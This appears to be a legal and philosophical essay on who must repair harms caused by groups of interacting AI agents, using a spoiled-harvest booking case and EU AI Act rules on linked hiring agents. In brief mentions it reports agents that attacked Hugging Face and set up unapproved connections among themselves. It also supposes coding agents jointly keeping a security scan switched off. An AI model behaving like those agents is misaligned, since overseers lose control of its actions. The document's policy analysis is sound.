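| Ground | Who should repair the harm | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whoever brought it about | Most harms have many necessary causes, and singling one out can be arbitrary |
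| Moral responsibility | Whoever was at fault | The party at fault may be unable to repair it |
| Outcome responsibility | Whoever foreseeably contributed to it, even blamelessly | Some foreseeable losses need no repair, such as customers lost to a better shop |
| Benefit | Whoever gained from it, even innocently | The beneficiary may have had no choice about gaining |
| Capacity | Whoever is able to repair it | People who saved their money may pay for the carelessness of people who didn't |
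| Community | Whoever shares a tie with the victims, such as nationality | Many ties could count, and some victims have no ties to anyone who can help |

Miller doesn't rank the grounds for assigning the duty. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes his remark that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them, so we have to rely on intuition. This is a serious weakness in court, because two judges with different intuitions could order different companies to pay. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that a state may escape the duty to relieve suffering even if it caused the suffering and was to blame for it.

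Dzah proposes putting capacity first, since nobody has a duty to do what they can't. We would list everyone able to help, then use the other grounds to choose among them. This makes the theory easier to apply, but a company could exploit it by running its agents through a subsidiary with no money. To prevent this, a court would have to count the resources of whoever controls the subsidiary.

### Young's social connection model

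Miller's grounds are easiest to use when there are only a few candidates. Iris Marion Young focused more on harms that arise when huge numbers of people follow ordinary rules, as when the choices of shoppers, retailers and factory owners together keep clothing workers in sweatshops. In Young's social connection model, everyone who takes part in a process that causes such harm shares a responsibility to help change it, whether or not they are to blame. They meet this responsibility by acting together, and those with more power over the process or more privilege within it should generally do more.

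*Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki, 2024) contrasts remedial reasoning with reparatory reasoning. Under reparatory reasoning, those who caused or gained from a harm must make up for it in proportion to what they caused or gained. Remedial reasoning starts with a situation that is too bad to leave alone, and the question is who should change it.

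The main objection to Young's model is that it doesn't specify how much each person should do. Iwaki points out that nobody can separate one person's contribution from a whole economic system, and that no participant can fix the system alone. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, warns that if a duty falls on "human beings collectively", each person can pass it to someone else. Another objection, which Martha Nussbaum raised in the foreword to Young's last book, is that people can put off a forward-looking duty forever if they never become blameworthy for neglecting it.

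Contributions are easier to trace when the participants are AI agents, because investigators can log their messages and replay an incident with one agent missing. But replays don't always show how to divide a loss, because sometimes removing any one of three agents would have prevented all of it.

### Strangers who could have organised

Sometimes the members of an unorganised group could have prevented a harm, but only by acting together. The philosopher Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car, one of whom starts to strangle another. None of the other five could stop the attacker alone, but together they could do it without serious injury. Held argued that if they do nothing and the victim dies, we can hold the five responsible even though they are a random collection of people.

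As Dzah explains, this requires that it was clear both that they had to act together and what they had to do. Held also considered cases where the right action isn't obvious, as when passers-by disagree about how to free someone trapped in a collapsed building. They might not be responsible for failing to free the victim, but they could be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide how to do it.

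Stephanie Collins doubts that an unorganised group can have duties, because it has no way of making decisions. In Collins's view, the duties belong to individuals, who should each take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once that group exists, it can have a duty of its own. This view is fairer to a passenger who called on the others to help and got no response.

Miller holds some unorganised groups responsible. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller’s Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, quotes his view that each member of a rioting mob bears an equal share of the duty to repair the damage, but argues that this account of collective responsibility fails. With equal shares, nobody has to trace who broke which window. But if companies owed equal shares for their agents, a company whose agent joined in for a minute would pay as much as one whose agent did most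 of the harm.

AI agents often have the abilities needed to organise, and those on the message board in July 2026 did so within hours. It is less clear whether they could have a duty to organise, because Held and Collins are writing about people, who already have moral duties. If List is right that an AI system can pursue goals without being a moral agent, an AI agent could be able to organise a rescue without having a duty to do so.

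Relying on agents to organise also creates a safety risk, because the channels and habits that help them do so would also help them form a group for a bad purpose. An operator can get much of the benefit by giving each agent a way to alert a human and pause its own work.

The arguments apply much better to the firms that run the agents. Firms can make agreements, and the law already gives them duties. For climate change, Miller proposes assigning the costs to states, which can coordinate their citizens, and letting each state divide its share internally. Firms can play the same role for AI agents.

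But companies can't organise during an incident that lasts only minutes or hours, so those whose agents regularly meet need to do it beforehand. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, explains why waiting is risky. When someone collapses in the street, each bystander is less likely to help if others are around. They take one another's inaction as a sign that the problem isn't serious or that nobody expects them to help, and no one in particular would be responsible if the person died. To remedy this, Miller suggests that an authority, such as a police officer, could give people tasks, or a shared norm could identify who should take the lead.

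### Four companies and a spoiled harvest

Suppose a company runs a platform where AI agents book refrigerated trucks, and three other companies' agents use it:

- A supermarket's agent books spare trucks in case of cancellations.
- A broker's agent buys bookings when demand rises and resells them.
- A haulier's agent cancels a booking whenever it can resell the truck for enough to cover the platform's small cancellation fee.

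One morning, a few cancellations lead the supermarket's agent to book more spares. The broker's agent detects rising demand and starts buying. Prices go up, so the haulier's agent cancels more bookings, and the cycle repeats. After four hours, a growers' cooperative has lost its confirmed trucks and can't find others, and $400,000 worth of strawberries spoil.

Nobody intended this, and the three agents never discussed the cooperative. The broker made $90,000 from the episode, the haulier $30,000 and the platform $20,000 in commission. The platform's monitoring software flagged the cancellations after an hour, when there was still time to find trucks, but no employee read the alert. Later replays show that removing any one of the three agents would have saved the harvest.

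| Ground | Whom it picks out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | All four companies | Each agent was necessary, and the platform's low fee made cancelling profitable |
| Moral responsibility | Mainly the platform | It left its own alert unread |
| Outcome responsibility | The haulier, the broker and the platform | A reasonable person would foresee that their practices could leave customers without trucks |
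| Benefit | The broker, the haulier and the platform | They made money from the episode |
| Capacity | The platform for stopping the cycle, and the supermarket for paying | The platform can pause all bookings, and the supermarket is the richest |
| Community | Every user of the platform | They share a marketplace, though this is a weak tie |

The grounds don't agree on one company, but they don't have to, because there are four different duties to assign.

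The duty to stop the cycle depends almost entirely on capacity. Withdrawing any one agent would have stopped it, but each of the three companies could see only its own agent's bookings. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between agents are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. In this case, however, the platform could see everything and pause trading, so it should have acted first. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, argues that capacity alone is too simple a test of who should remedy an injustice, and asks in what order different parties should act. If the platform failed to respond to a warning, each company should have withdrawn its own agent without waiting for the others.

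Compensation depends more on fault and benefit. One defensible division would first take back the $140,000 that the companies made. It would then charge half of the remaining $260,000 to the platform, which was most at fault, and a quarter each to the broker and the haulier:

| | Gains returned | Share of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $20,000 | $130,000 | $150,000 |
| Broker | $90,000 | $65,000 | $155,000 |
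| Haulier | $30,000 | $65,000 | $95,000 |
| Supermarket | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone with different intuitions could defend other figures. If the four companies that caused the harm shared the compensation equally, each would pay $100,000, including the supermarket. If they paid in proportion to their gains, the broker would pay about $257,000. The broker might object that it only outbid the cooperative, and that losing to a competitor doesn't normally entitle anyone to compensation. That defence is stronger for the broker than for the haulier, which cancelled confirmed bookings. However the compensation is divided, the platform could pay the cooperative at once and recover the other shares later, so that the growers don't have to wait for the companies to agree.

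An American court might not reach this result. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo doesn't expect courts to impose strict liability (liability without fault) on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If a court applied that standard to these four companies, the unread alert would give the cooperative a good claim against the platform, but the broker might keep its $90,000.

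A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for what it does. This rule would cover the broker and the haulier without proof of negligence. It would also cover the supermarket, but it might not cover the platform, which ran the marketplace but none of the three agents. A court would still have to divide the loss. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible, but no agent was orchestrating the others here. The court would have to use one of Srinivasan's other options, proportional fault or joint and several liability.

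The platform has the records needed for an investigation, but it has the most to lose from one. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that fear of being sued discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The platform should therefore have to preserve its records and give them to an independent investigator to analyse. The four companies should share the cost of the investigation. Lawmakers could keep the investigator's conclusions out of damages suits, as US law does with federal accident investigators' reports on plane crashes, while still letting the growers use the records as evidence. The records are useful only if they connect each agent to a company, so Srinivasan recommends identity standards as well as logs at every handoff.

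The duty to redesign falls on all four companies. The platform can raise its cancellation fee and pause trading automatically when cancellations surge. The haulier can stop its agent from cancelling bookings for perishable goods, and the broker and supermarket can limit how many trucks their agents hold. Young's model explains why the supermarket should help, although it did nothing wrong and owes no compensation. If the supermarket changes nothing and the same thing happens next summer, it will be partly to blame, because it will have known about the danger. Adding a deadline, and blame for missing it, answers much of Nussbaum's objection.

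None of these allocations depends on whether the three agents formed one agent. A finding that they did might change the redesign, since a group with its own goal could get around the new limits, but it wouldn't give the growers anyone else to claim from.

### Seizing an agent like a ship

The growers can recover their money because companies are responsible for the agents. But Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then harms someone, the victim may find no person or company to sue.

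Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies. Claimants can therefore sue the ship itself, in an action *in rem* ("against the thing"). A court arrests the ship and can order its sale to pay the judgment if the owners don't defend it and satisfy the claim. Nobody has to believe that the ship did anything wrong. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

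Seizing the funds could work against an agent that pays for its own servers. Seizing the software would usually raise little money, because it may be a copy of a model that anyone can download or rent. A ship, by contrast, is valuable, has to enter port, and can't copy itself. Still, seizing the software could preserve the agent's memory and logs, which investigators might need more than claimants need the proceeds of a sale.

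Seizure would have been of little use after the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were running on OpenAI's computing budget, and most of their runs had ended before anyone could have gone to court. In the strawberry case, the agents' money belonged to their companies, so seizing it would only be another way of making those companies pay.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance sets money aside before any harm occurs, as it does for cars. Each operator would have to insure its agents before connecting them to a platform. The policies would have to cover losses that arise only from interactions between agents. Otherwise, each insurer could blame the other operators' agents.

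Insurers need to know what they are covering, but an agent's behaviour can change with its model, instructions and permissions. Insurers also rely on losses being fairly independent. If thousands of copies of one model fail on the same day, an insurer that expected claims to arrive gradually could run out of money.

A compensation fund can pay victims even if nobody can identify the agents that did the harm. The international system for oil spills from tankers combines such a fund with insurance. The shipowner usually has to pay for damage up to a limit, even without proof of fault, and must carry insurance to cover this. If losses exceed the limit or the owner can't pay, a fund financed by companies that receive oil shipped by sea can cover the rest.

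A booking platform could use the same two layers. If it handled $2 billion of bookings a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $1 million, enough to cover two and a half losses like the growers'. A flat levy would charge careful and careless operators alike, but the fund could correct this by charging more to operators whose agents cause more trouble and by recovering money from those at fault. The money would still always come from the operators, so neither insurance nor a fund would make the collective itself answerable the way seizing its own money would.

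### Companies run by AI

Another option is to give AI-run businesses their own legal status. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law in May 2026 to create such a status. According to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), these "non-human corporations" could sign contracts and hold assets, and wouldn't need human shareholders.

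Even the most autonomous version, recorded on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If the promoter's liability covers only those obligations, someone harmed by the company years later might have a claim only against the company's assets.

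The plan was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". But in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company registry, describes the bill as less radical than the media coverage suggests, and proposes giving AI legal personality to regulate it.

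Who is right depends largely on how much money such a company would have to keep. A company with the right to hold assets could still pay out its profits each week and have almost nothing left when a claim arrives. A minimum reserve or compulsory insurance would reduce this risk, as would making the promoter liable for later harms too.

Legal status also wouldn't solve the problem of collectives that span several companies. In the strawberry case, the cycle that ruined the harvest involved agents from three companies. If the broker were a non-human corporation, the growers could sue it like an ordinary company, but they still couldn't sue all the agents in the cycle as a single defendant.

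### What a short-lived collective lacks

Each of these arrangements needs money and something that stays identifiable long enough for a claimant to reach it:

| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | What has to stay identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The agent's own funds or property | The agent or its accounts |
| Compulsory insurance | Operators' premiums | The insured agent or its operator |
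| Compensation fund | Levies on operators or platforms | The fund and those who pay into it |
| AI-run company | The company's assets | The registered company |

A collective that exists for four hours has no account of its own and no lasting name. Its members may join another group the next day or stop running altogether. A court could give the collective a name, but it would still have no money to repair the harm.

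A fund works best here because only the fund and its contributors have to last. Platforms could also ask operators for a deposit and return it, say, 90 days after an agent's last transaction. The growers could then claim against the deposit even if the agents were gone when the growers found the spoiled fruit. In an open environment with no platform to collect deposits or levies, regulators would have to put the obligation on companies that outlast the agents, such as those that rent out the computing power.

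## Deciding whether linked agents are one system in law

The European Union's AI Act defines most of its duties in terms of "AI systems", so a company whose agents work together needs to know whether it has one system or several. The answer can determine whether anyone must test the agents and, if so, who.

Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The heaviest duties, including risk management, testing and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, which include those intended for sensitive uses such as hiring. These duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system in its work, has lighter duties.

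### Seven elements and no rule for counting

Article 3(1) defines an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements:

| Element | The Commission's explanation | What follows for linked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system has hardware and software components | One system can have many parts, but there is no rule for deciding which parts belong to it |
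| Autonomy | It has some independence from human involvement | Each agent can pass, and so can the group, because independence from other agents isn't part of the test |
| Adaptiveness | It may learn during use, but doesn't have to | Nothing |
| Objectives | These can be explicit, or implicit in its behaviour | Agents with different objectives could still be one system, because a system can have several |
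| Inference | It does more than follow rules that people wrote | A fixed script that links agents isn't an AI system, but could be part of one |
| Outputs | It produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Linking agents can change the type of output, because a recommendation that takes effect automatically becomes a decision |
| Influence on an environment | The environment can be physical or digital | Other agents could be part of an agent's environment, or part of the same system |

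The element about objectives is the most relevant to whether a group has a goal of its own. The Commission accepts objectives that nobody wrote down, if observers can deduce them from the system's behaviour. So if eight coding agents shared the goal of keeping a security scan switched off, that could be the implicit objective of one system. But an observer must first decide whose behaviour to study, and the definition contains no guidance on that.

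Other parts of the Act show that linked agents can be one system or several. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", under which misuse can result from interaction with "other AI systems". That phrase would be pointless if every interaction merged two systems into one. Article 25 also covers suppliers whose AI systems become part of someone else's high-risk AI system, so one system can contain another.

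In a later statement, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition but that the existing definitions of AI systems and models cover agents. A typical agent contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it also has an interface. The Commission notes that "agentic AI" sometimes refers to configurations of several agents, but doesn't explain when such a configuration is one system. It also calls its views on agents preliminary.

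Lawmakers left the definition of an AI system unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, so they did not settle whether linked agents are one system. They did postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and narrow the definition of a safety component.

### The Commission's draft answer

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, comes closest to a rule for counting systems. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would treat the combination as a single system. It explicitly applies this to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system.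 Parts that are "genuinely separable" and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose are not treated as part of the combined system.

The combination counts as one system "for the purpose of high-risk classification", which does not settle whether it is one agent, or one defendant in a lawsuit. Other laws can draw the line elsewhere. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that providers of agents have simultaneous duties under data protection, cybersecurity and product liability law, among others. Data protection law, for example, places its duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, regardless of how many systems process it.

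The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Three hiring agents from three suppliers

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. It buys three agents, each from a different supplier, and links them. The first gathers the applications, the second summarises each one in five lines, and the third ranks the candidates from the summaries.

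Recruitment is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions and meet at least one of four conditions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour.

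The three agents are classified differently when each is assessed separately. In the European Commission's examples of hiring tools, one that organises information from CVs in a searchable database is exempt, while one that searches online for candidates and produces a shortlist is high-risk. The gathering agent could be either, depending on whether it files incoming applications or searches for candidates.

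The summarising agent is harder to classify. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission accepts that converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories can be preparatory, but it does not accept this for producing "competence profiles" that affect who makes the shortlist. A summary that lists jobs and dates is closer to converting or sorting. One that calls a candidate "a strong communicator" evaluates the person, so it is probably profiling, which would remove the exemption. Even a neutral summary omits information, and this can affect the ranking.

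The ranking agent is clearly high-risk because it evaluates candidates. Adding a recruiter to approve its list would not change the classification, since the Commission looks at what the system is for.

| | If they are three systems | If they are one system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Each supplier, for its own agent | Probably the employer, or whoever sells the combination under its own name |
| Gathering agent | Exempt if it only files applications | Part of a high-risk system |
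| Summarising agent | Possibly exempt if its summaries are neutral | Part of a high-risk system |
| Ranking agent | High-risk | Part of a high-risk system |
| Effect of profiling | The ranking agent can't be exempt | No part of the system can be exempt |
| Testing | Only the ranking agent's supplier has the full duty | The combination's provider must test all three together |

The last row matters most to applicants. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants took time off to care for children. Their CVs explain this, but the summaries give only the dates, and the ranking agent marks down unexplained gaps. Its supplier tested it on full CVs and found no problem. If the law treats the agents as three systems, that supplier should still consider foreseeable interactions with other AI systems, but it may not know that this summarising agent exists. If the law treats them as one system, somebody has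 to test the ranking on the summaries it will actually receive.

### Who becomes the provider

The employer is probably the provider of a combined system because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The employer would then take on duties designed mainly for companies that build AI, even if it thought it was just a customer.

Even if the agents remain three systems, the employer can become the provider of one of them. As the European Commission summarises Article 25, this happens to a company that:

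- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose the summarising agent's supplier sells it for condensing news articles and consistently rules out hiring. If the employer uses it to write competence profiles of applicants, the employer has changed its purpose and becomes its provider. If the supplier instead advertises the agent as suitable for any document, the Commission would treat foreseeable high-risk uses as intended, even if a line in the terms of service excludes them. The supplier would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

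The ranking agent is different because the employer uses it for the purpose its supplier intended. The supplier stays the provider unless feeding the agent summaries instead of full CVs is a substantial modification. That would require a change that the supplier's original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance with the high-risk rules. A change in the inputs may not be a change to the system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify this.

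### Whether splitting a system avoids the duties

A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting up the ranking agent. One agent could extract each applicant's years of relevant experience, another could label the applicant's degree, and a fixed program could sort the results by a formula. The company could call the first two tasks narrow and procedural. The sorting program would not be an AI system, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude software that only sorts or filters data by rules people have written. The employer would still get a ranked list, apparently without using a high-risk system.

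This trick has limits even if each part counts as a separate system. A person or an agent still has to decide which experience is relevant, and the Commission says in the draft guidelines that scoring data, or labelling it "useful" or "less useful", is not a narrow procedural task. An AI agent that makes that judgment is therefore likely to be high-risk on its own. A person could make it instead by writing precise criteria, which would leave less of the evaluation to AI, though the agents could still extract the facts wrongly.

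Splitting works better when each agent has only a little influence. Each of ten agents could make a small choice about which facts to keep, and none might materially influence the outcome alone. The draft's rule about combinations is most useful in such cases. In a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer named Horion welcomes the rule as a way to prevent "artificial segmentation" of systems made of interacting modules.

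A provider that claims an exemption must also write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. If the suppliers of all ten agents had registered exemptions for hiring, an inspector could find the registrations, but they would not necessarily show that one employer had linked the agents.

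### The objection from suppliers

BSA, a software industry group, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the Commission's rule makes suppliers responsible for choices they don't control. For example, a company that sells a harmless tool could face high-risk duties if a customer builds it into something else. BSA points out that Article 25 already makes the company that changes a system's purpose responsible. It also says that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" are too vague to apply and could cover a whole business process.

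BSA has found a real problem, although its members would benefit from lighter rules. The draft's main rule classifies the combination, which would allow whoever assembled it to be treated as the provider. But a later paragraph classifies the component itself as high-risk once it is part of a complex system. The paragraph also mentions components of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems" without repeating the condition about influencing a decision. Read literally, it would make an agent that only sends acknowledgement emails lose its exemption by joining the hiring pipeline, though elsewhere the Commission would let separable tools like this keep the exemption.

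Another problem is that the draft requires a provider to classify its system before putting it on the market, when it can't know what its customers will connect it to. The obvious fix is to classify the combination as one high-risk system, treat whoever combined the parts as its provider, and judge each part by its intended purpose at the time its supplier sold it. Suppliers would still need to give that provider enough information and access to test the whole system.

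### Groups that nobody meant to create

The draft rule suits pipelines better than groups that form by themselves, because it depends on an intended purpose. The employer intended its three agents to help with hiring. When booking agents left a cooperative's strawberries to spoil, nobody had intended those agents to do anything together, so the group had no provider whose documents could state its purpose. An authority could still examine each agent separately, but booking trucks isn't a listed high-risk use.

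The Act might not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face either, even if OpenAI had run its test in Europe. The Act excludes research and testing before a system or model goes on the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached another company's servers, although OpenAI had not planned a real-world test.

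The drafters' reliance on purpose lets a company know its duties before launch, without anyone having to prove that a collective has a goal.

### Laws about developers and their models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead put duties on companies that develop the most powerful AI models, so regulators mostly don't have to count systems. If three suppliers built their hiring agents on one company's model, there would be at least three agents but only one model and one developer to regulate.

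California's SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" in terms very close to the European definition of an AI system, and that definition alone might fit a group of agents. But the law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose three developers each train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and someone links them. Their training adds up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but the definition doesn't combine separate developers' training, so none of the models reaches the threshold. The group could be more capable than a single frontier model and still fall outside the law.

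SB 53 can apply to more than one developer if the models are all above the threshold. The law centers on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model can materially contribute to harm without being the only cause. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to it.

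So if three developers' agents together shut down a power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, all three developers could have had a risk to assess, but each would have assessed only its own model. It isn't clear that any developer would have had the job of considering the three together beforehand, and each might reasonably have judged its own contribution too unlikely to plan for. Most of the harms discussed so far are also far too small to qualify, including the spoiled strawberries, which cost $400,000. A hiring pipeline that rejected every parent would probably not involve the kind of conduct required, whatever it cost.

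The New York and Illinois laws, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also focus on large developers of frontier models. They therefore probably leave the same gap for combinations of agents, though this depends on how each statute defines a model and an incident. New York revised its act after passing it, so a developer needs to check the current text. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask whether a developer tests its agents alongside other companies' agents, but can't make another company take part.

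These laws mostly complement the European rules on systems. A developer can fix a dangerous tendency in a model once for everyone who uses it, but it can't know that an employer has connected a summarising agent to a ranking agent that penalises gaps.

### Four ways to draft the rule

A legislator who wanted to settle the question could define a system by its function, by who controls it or by how it is deployed. The fourth option is to regulate the outcome and leave systems uncounted. The three definitions give different answers for the hiring pipeline, the booking agents and the agents that attacked Hugging Face:

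| Linked agents are one system if... | Hiring pipeline | Booking agents | Agents on the message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| They jointly perform one function | One | Several, since each served a different company's purpose | Unclear, since they had separate tasks but shared much of the work |
| One organisation controls them | One | Several | One |
| Someone deploys them together | One | Possibly one, since they used one platform | One, though OpenAI meant them to work alone |

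The Commission's draft mostly defines a system by its function. This definition is hard to evade by buying agents from different suppliers, because it depends on what the agents do together. But a company could describe one function as several, for instance by calling the summaries "general information" that recruiters happen to read before ranking people. The definition can also be too broad. A calendar, an email filter and a translation tool all contribute to hiring, so without a strict test of influence they would all count as part of the system.

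A definition based on **common control** identifies someone who can change or stop the agents. Companies could evade it by dividing control among subsidiaries or contractors, so a legislator would have to count affiliates together, as SB 53 does when it measures a developer's revenue. Even then, the definition would miss harms that arise between the agents of independent companies. It would also group too many agents together within a large company. If a bank ran 400 agents, its fraud detector and its canteen's menu planner would be parts of one system, and any change to the menu planner could require a new assessment of both.

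Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, the part that coordinates agents. This narrower version of control would leave out the menu planner. It suits a team with a lead agent, but a group of peers has no orchestrator, and a developer could escape the rule by removing the orchestrator from its system.

The law could treat agents as one system if someone launches them together or gives them the same accounts and data. Inspectors can check this from contracts and technical records. But a company could launch three agents as separate products in January and link them in March, so the rule would have to cover later connections. Agents can also create connections that nobody approved, as OpenAI's did. If sharing infrastructure were enough, the agents of thousands of unrelated customers of one cloud provider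 would count as one system.

A rule about outcomes could require an employer to investigate whenever one group's success rate falls below 80% of another's, a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines. If 160 of 800 applicants under 50 reach the interview stage (20%) but only 20 of 200 older applicants do (10%), the ratio is 50%, and the employer would have to find out why, regardless of whether it used one system, three or none. The employer could evade the rule by inviting more older applicants to interviews and rejecting them there, so the rule should also cover final hires. The rule would also trigger unnecessary investigations when numbers are small, because with five older applicants, a single decision changes their success rate by 20 percentage points.

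Outcome rules also apply only after something has gone wrong. That may be tolerable for a low interview rate, which is measurable and sometimes reversible, but a legislator wouldn't want to wait for a successful attack on a power grid before requiring tests of the agents. When harm does occur, responsibility still has to be divided, as Colorado's rule on fault does for certain discrimination claims.

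For high-risk decisions about individuals, the best definition probably combines function with the act of connecting. A drafter could write:

> Two or more AI systems are one system for the purposes of this Part if a person connects them, or knowingly lets them remain connected, and their outputs together materially influence a decision about an individual. That person is the provider of the combined system.

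Under this rule, the employer would be the provider of its hiring pipeline, and the acknowledgement emails would stay outside. The words "knowingly lets them remain connected" cover agents that improvise a channel, once somebody has noticed the channel. A company could try to avoid noticing, so the rule would need a separate duty to monitor connections.

The rule would be hard on a ten-person firm that takes on a provider's duties just by linking two cheap tools. The law could let a supplier take over those duties by contract if it has tested the combination and sells it for that use. The rule also would not cover the spoiled strawberries, because it applies only to decisions about individuals. Open markets need a different rule, such as one requiring the platform to watch for harmful interactions and pause trading when it finds them.
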